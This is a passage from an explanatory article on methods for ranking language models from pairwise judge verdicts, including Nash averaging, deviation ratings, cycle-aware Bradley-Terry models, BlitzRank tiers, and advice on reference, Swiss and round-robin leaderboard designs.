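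Nash averaging, an older method from game theory, is clone-invariant. It rates every model by its results against a Nash equilibrium, which is a mix of models that no single model can beat on average. If there are several such mixes, it uses the most even one. A copy shares the original's weight in the mix, so adding one doesn't change the other ratings.

When one model beats all the others, Nash averaging compares every model with that one alone. In the invented example, R wins most of its comparisons with every opponent, so the mix contains only R. Nash averaging then gives the same order as a leaderboard with R as its reference, with B above A. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in their averaged verdicts, so at least one of their 20 models must be unbeaten. Unless several models tie for first place, Nash averaging would compare all 20 with that model. Although Nash averaging was designed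 to resist copies, it can therefore end up using the strongest model as the reference, which was the worst choice in the Arena-Hard experiment.

Marris and colleagues' deviation ratings extend clone invariance to games with more than two players, so a third player can choose the task. That player gains by choosing tasks on which the two models' results differ. On LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, four models tied for first place: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each was particularly good at a different task. The tie is a reasonable description of the field, but a developer choosing between two of these models would have to decide which tasks matter.

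Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, applied a similar game to a judge's verdicts. They also simulated developers who repeatedly add whichever model gets the highest rating. With Elo ratings, the new models specialised in skills common among the prompts. Choosing new prompts that best separated the existing models, a criterion similar to Arena-Hard's, made this specialisation worse. The game-based ratings preserved a wider range of skills.

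The simulation had no judge, so it couldn't measure favouritism. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge in their experiment with real models, and warned that self-preference could have affected the results. Clone invariance prevents repeated entries from counting several times, but it doesn't correct biased verdicts. It also formally covers only exact copies, so for near copies they used a diversity measure that treats similar models or prompts as partly redundant.

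### Ratings that allow cycles

To represent cycles, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a second term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that i beats j = (r_i − r_j) + v_iᵀ W v_j.

The r values work like Bradley-Terry strengths. Each v is a unit vector, and W is a matrix that makes the second term change sign when i and j swap. In two dimensions, with the simplest such matrix, the second term is the sine of the angle between the two vectors. If three answers have equal r and their vectors are spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle, each answer beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, a win rate of 70%, where the Bradley-Terry model would predict 50% for every pair.

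An earlier method, the General Preference Model, uses only the second term. Huang and colleagues prove that in two dimensions it can't represent both a cycle and an answer that beats every member of it. More dimensions make this possible for some cycles, but any fixed number fails for others. Adding r solves the problem because a dominant answer can have a much higher r than the rest.

Huang and colleagues designed the model to learn preferences for training and tested it on individual answers. A leaderboard would still need to derive a ranking from it, and r is the natural score. In the theorem behind their model, the cyclic part averages to zero over all possible opponents, which makes r a model's average log-odds against them. In the invented example, these log-odds add up to 0.08 for A and −0.08 for B. Adding the near copy of R changes them to −0.33 and −0.28, which puts B ahead again.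 Allowing for cycles describes the verdicts better, but the ranking still depends on the pool.

*BlitzRank* puts the models in a cycle in the same tier instead of forcing an order on them. This would suit a leaderboard with real cycles, but the method depends heavily on win rates near 50%. In the invented example, A beats B by 52% to 48%, and with 750 independent verdicts the standard error is 1.8 points. Noise could easily reverse that result and, if other models were involved, create or remove a cycle. A tier based on such a result needs a test of whether the cycle is larger than chance would produce.

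### Which design to use

For a public leaderboard with at least 600 prompts, one well-chosen reference is probably the best value. In the 2026 experiment, the round robin needed 11 times as many verdicts and improved average agreement with humans by less than two pairs. If the operator can pay for more verdicts, a Swiss design is the better next step, because it adds comparisons between models of similar strength without requiring every possible pairing. It also works when new models make the old reference too weak. The operator should fix the random choices, repeat the ranking with other choices and check whether closely related entries change the order.

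One practical advantage of a fixed reference is that adding a candidate leaves existing scores unchanged. In a Swiss or round-robin leaderboard, a new entrant can change the scores of models that nobody has retested, so the leaderboard needs to publish its participant list with each version of the ranking.

A paper that compares three methods should judge all three pairs directly, which takes no more judgments than comparing each method with an outside reference. If the methods are about equally good and the verdicts on 750 prompts are independent, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 10 Elo points with direct comparisons, down from 18 with a reference. The paper can report the three win rates without a Bradley-Terry fit, since the fit wouldn't change the order. If the three methods form a cycle too large to be noise, the paper shouldn't name an overall winner.

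When a new method has a natural baseline, such as DPO for a variant of DPO, a single direct comparison answers the main question. It takes 750 verdicts and avoids the effects of an outside reference and of other models in the pool. But if the new variant beats DPO 55% of the time and SimPO beats DPO 57% of the time, ranking SimPO above the new variant on those results would make DPO the reference. Comparing SimPO with the new variant directly takes another 750 verdicts.
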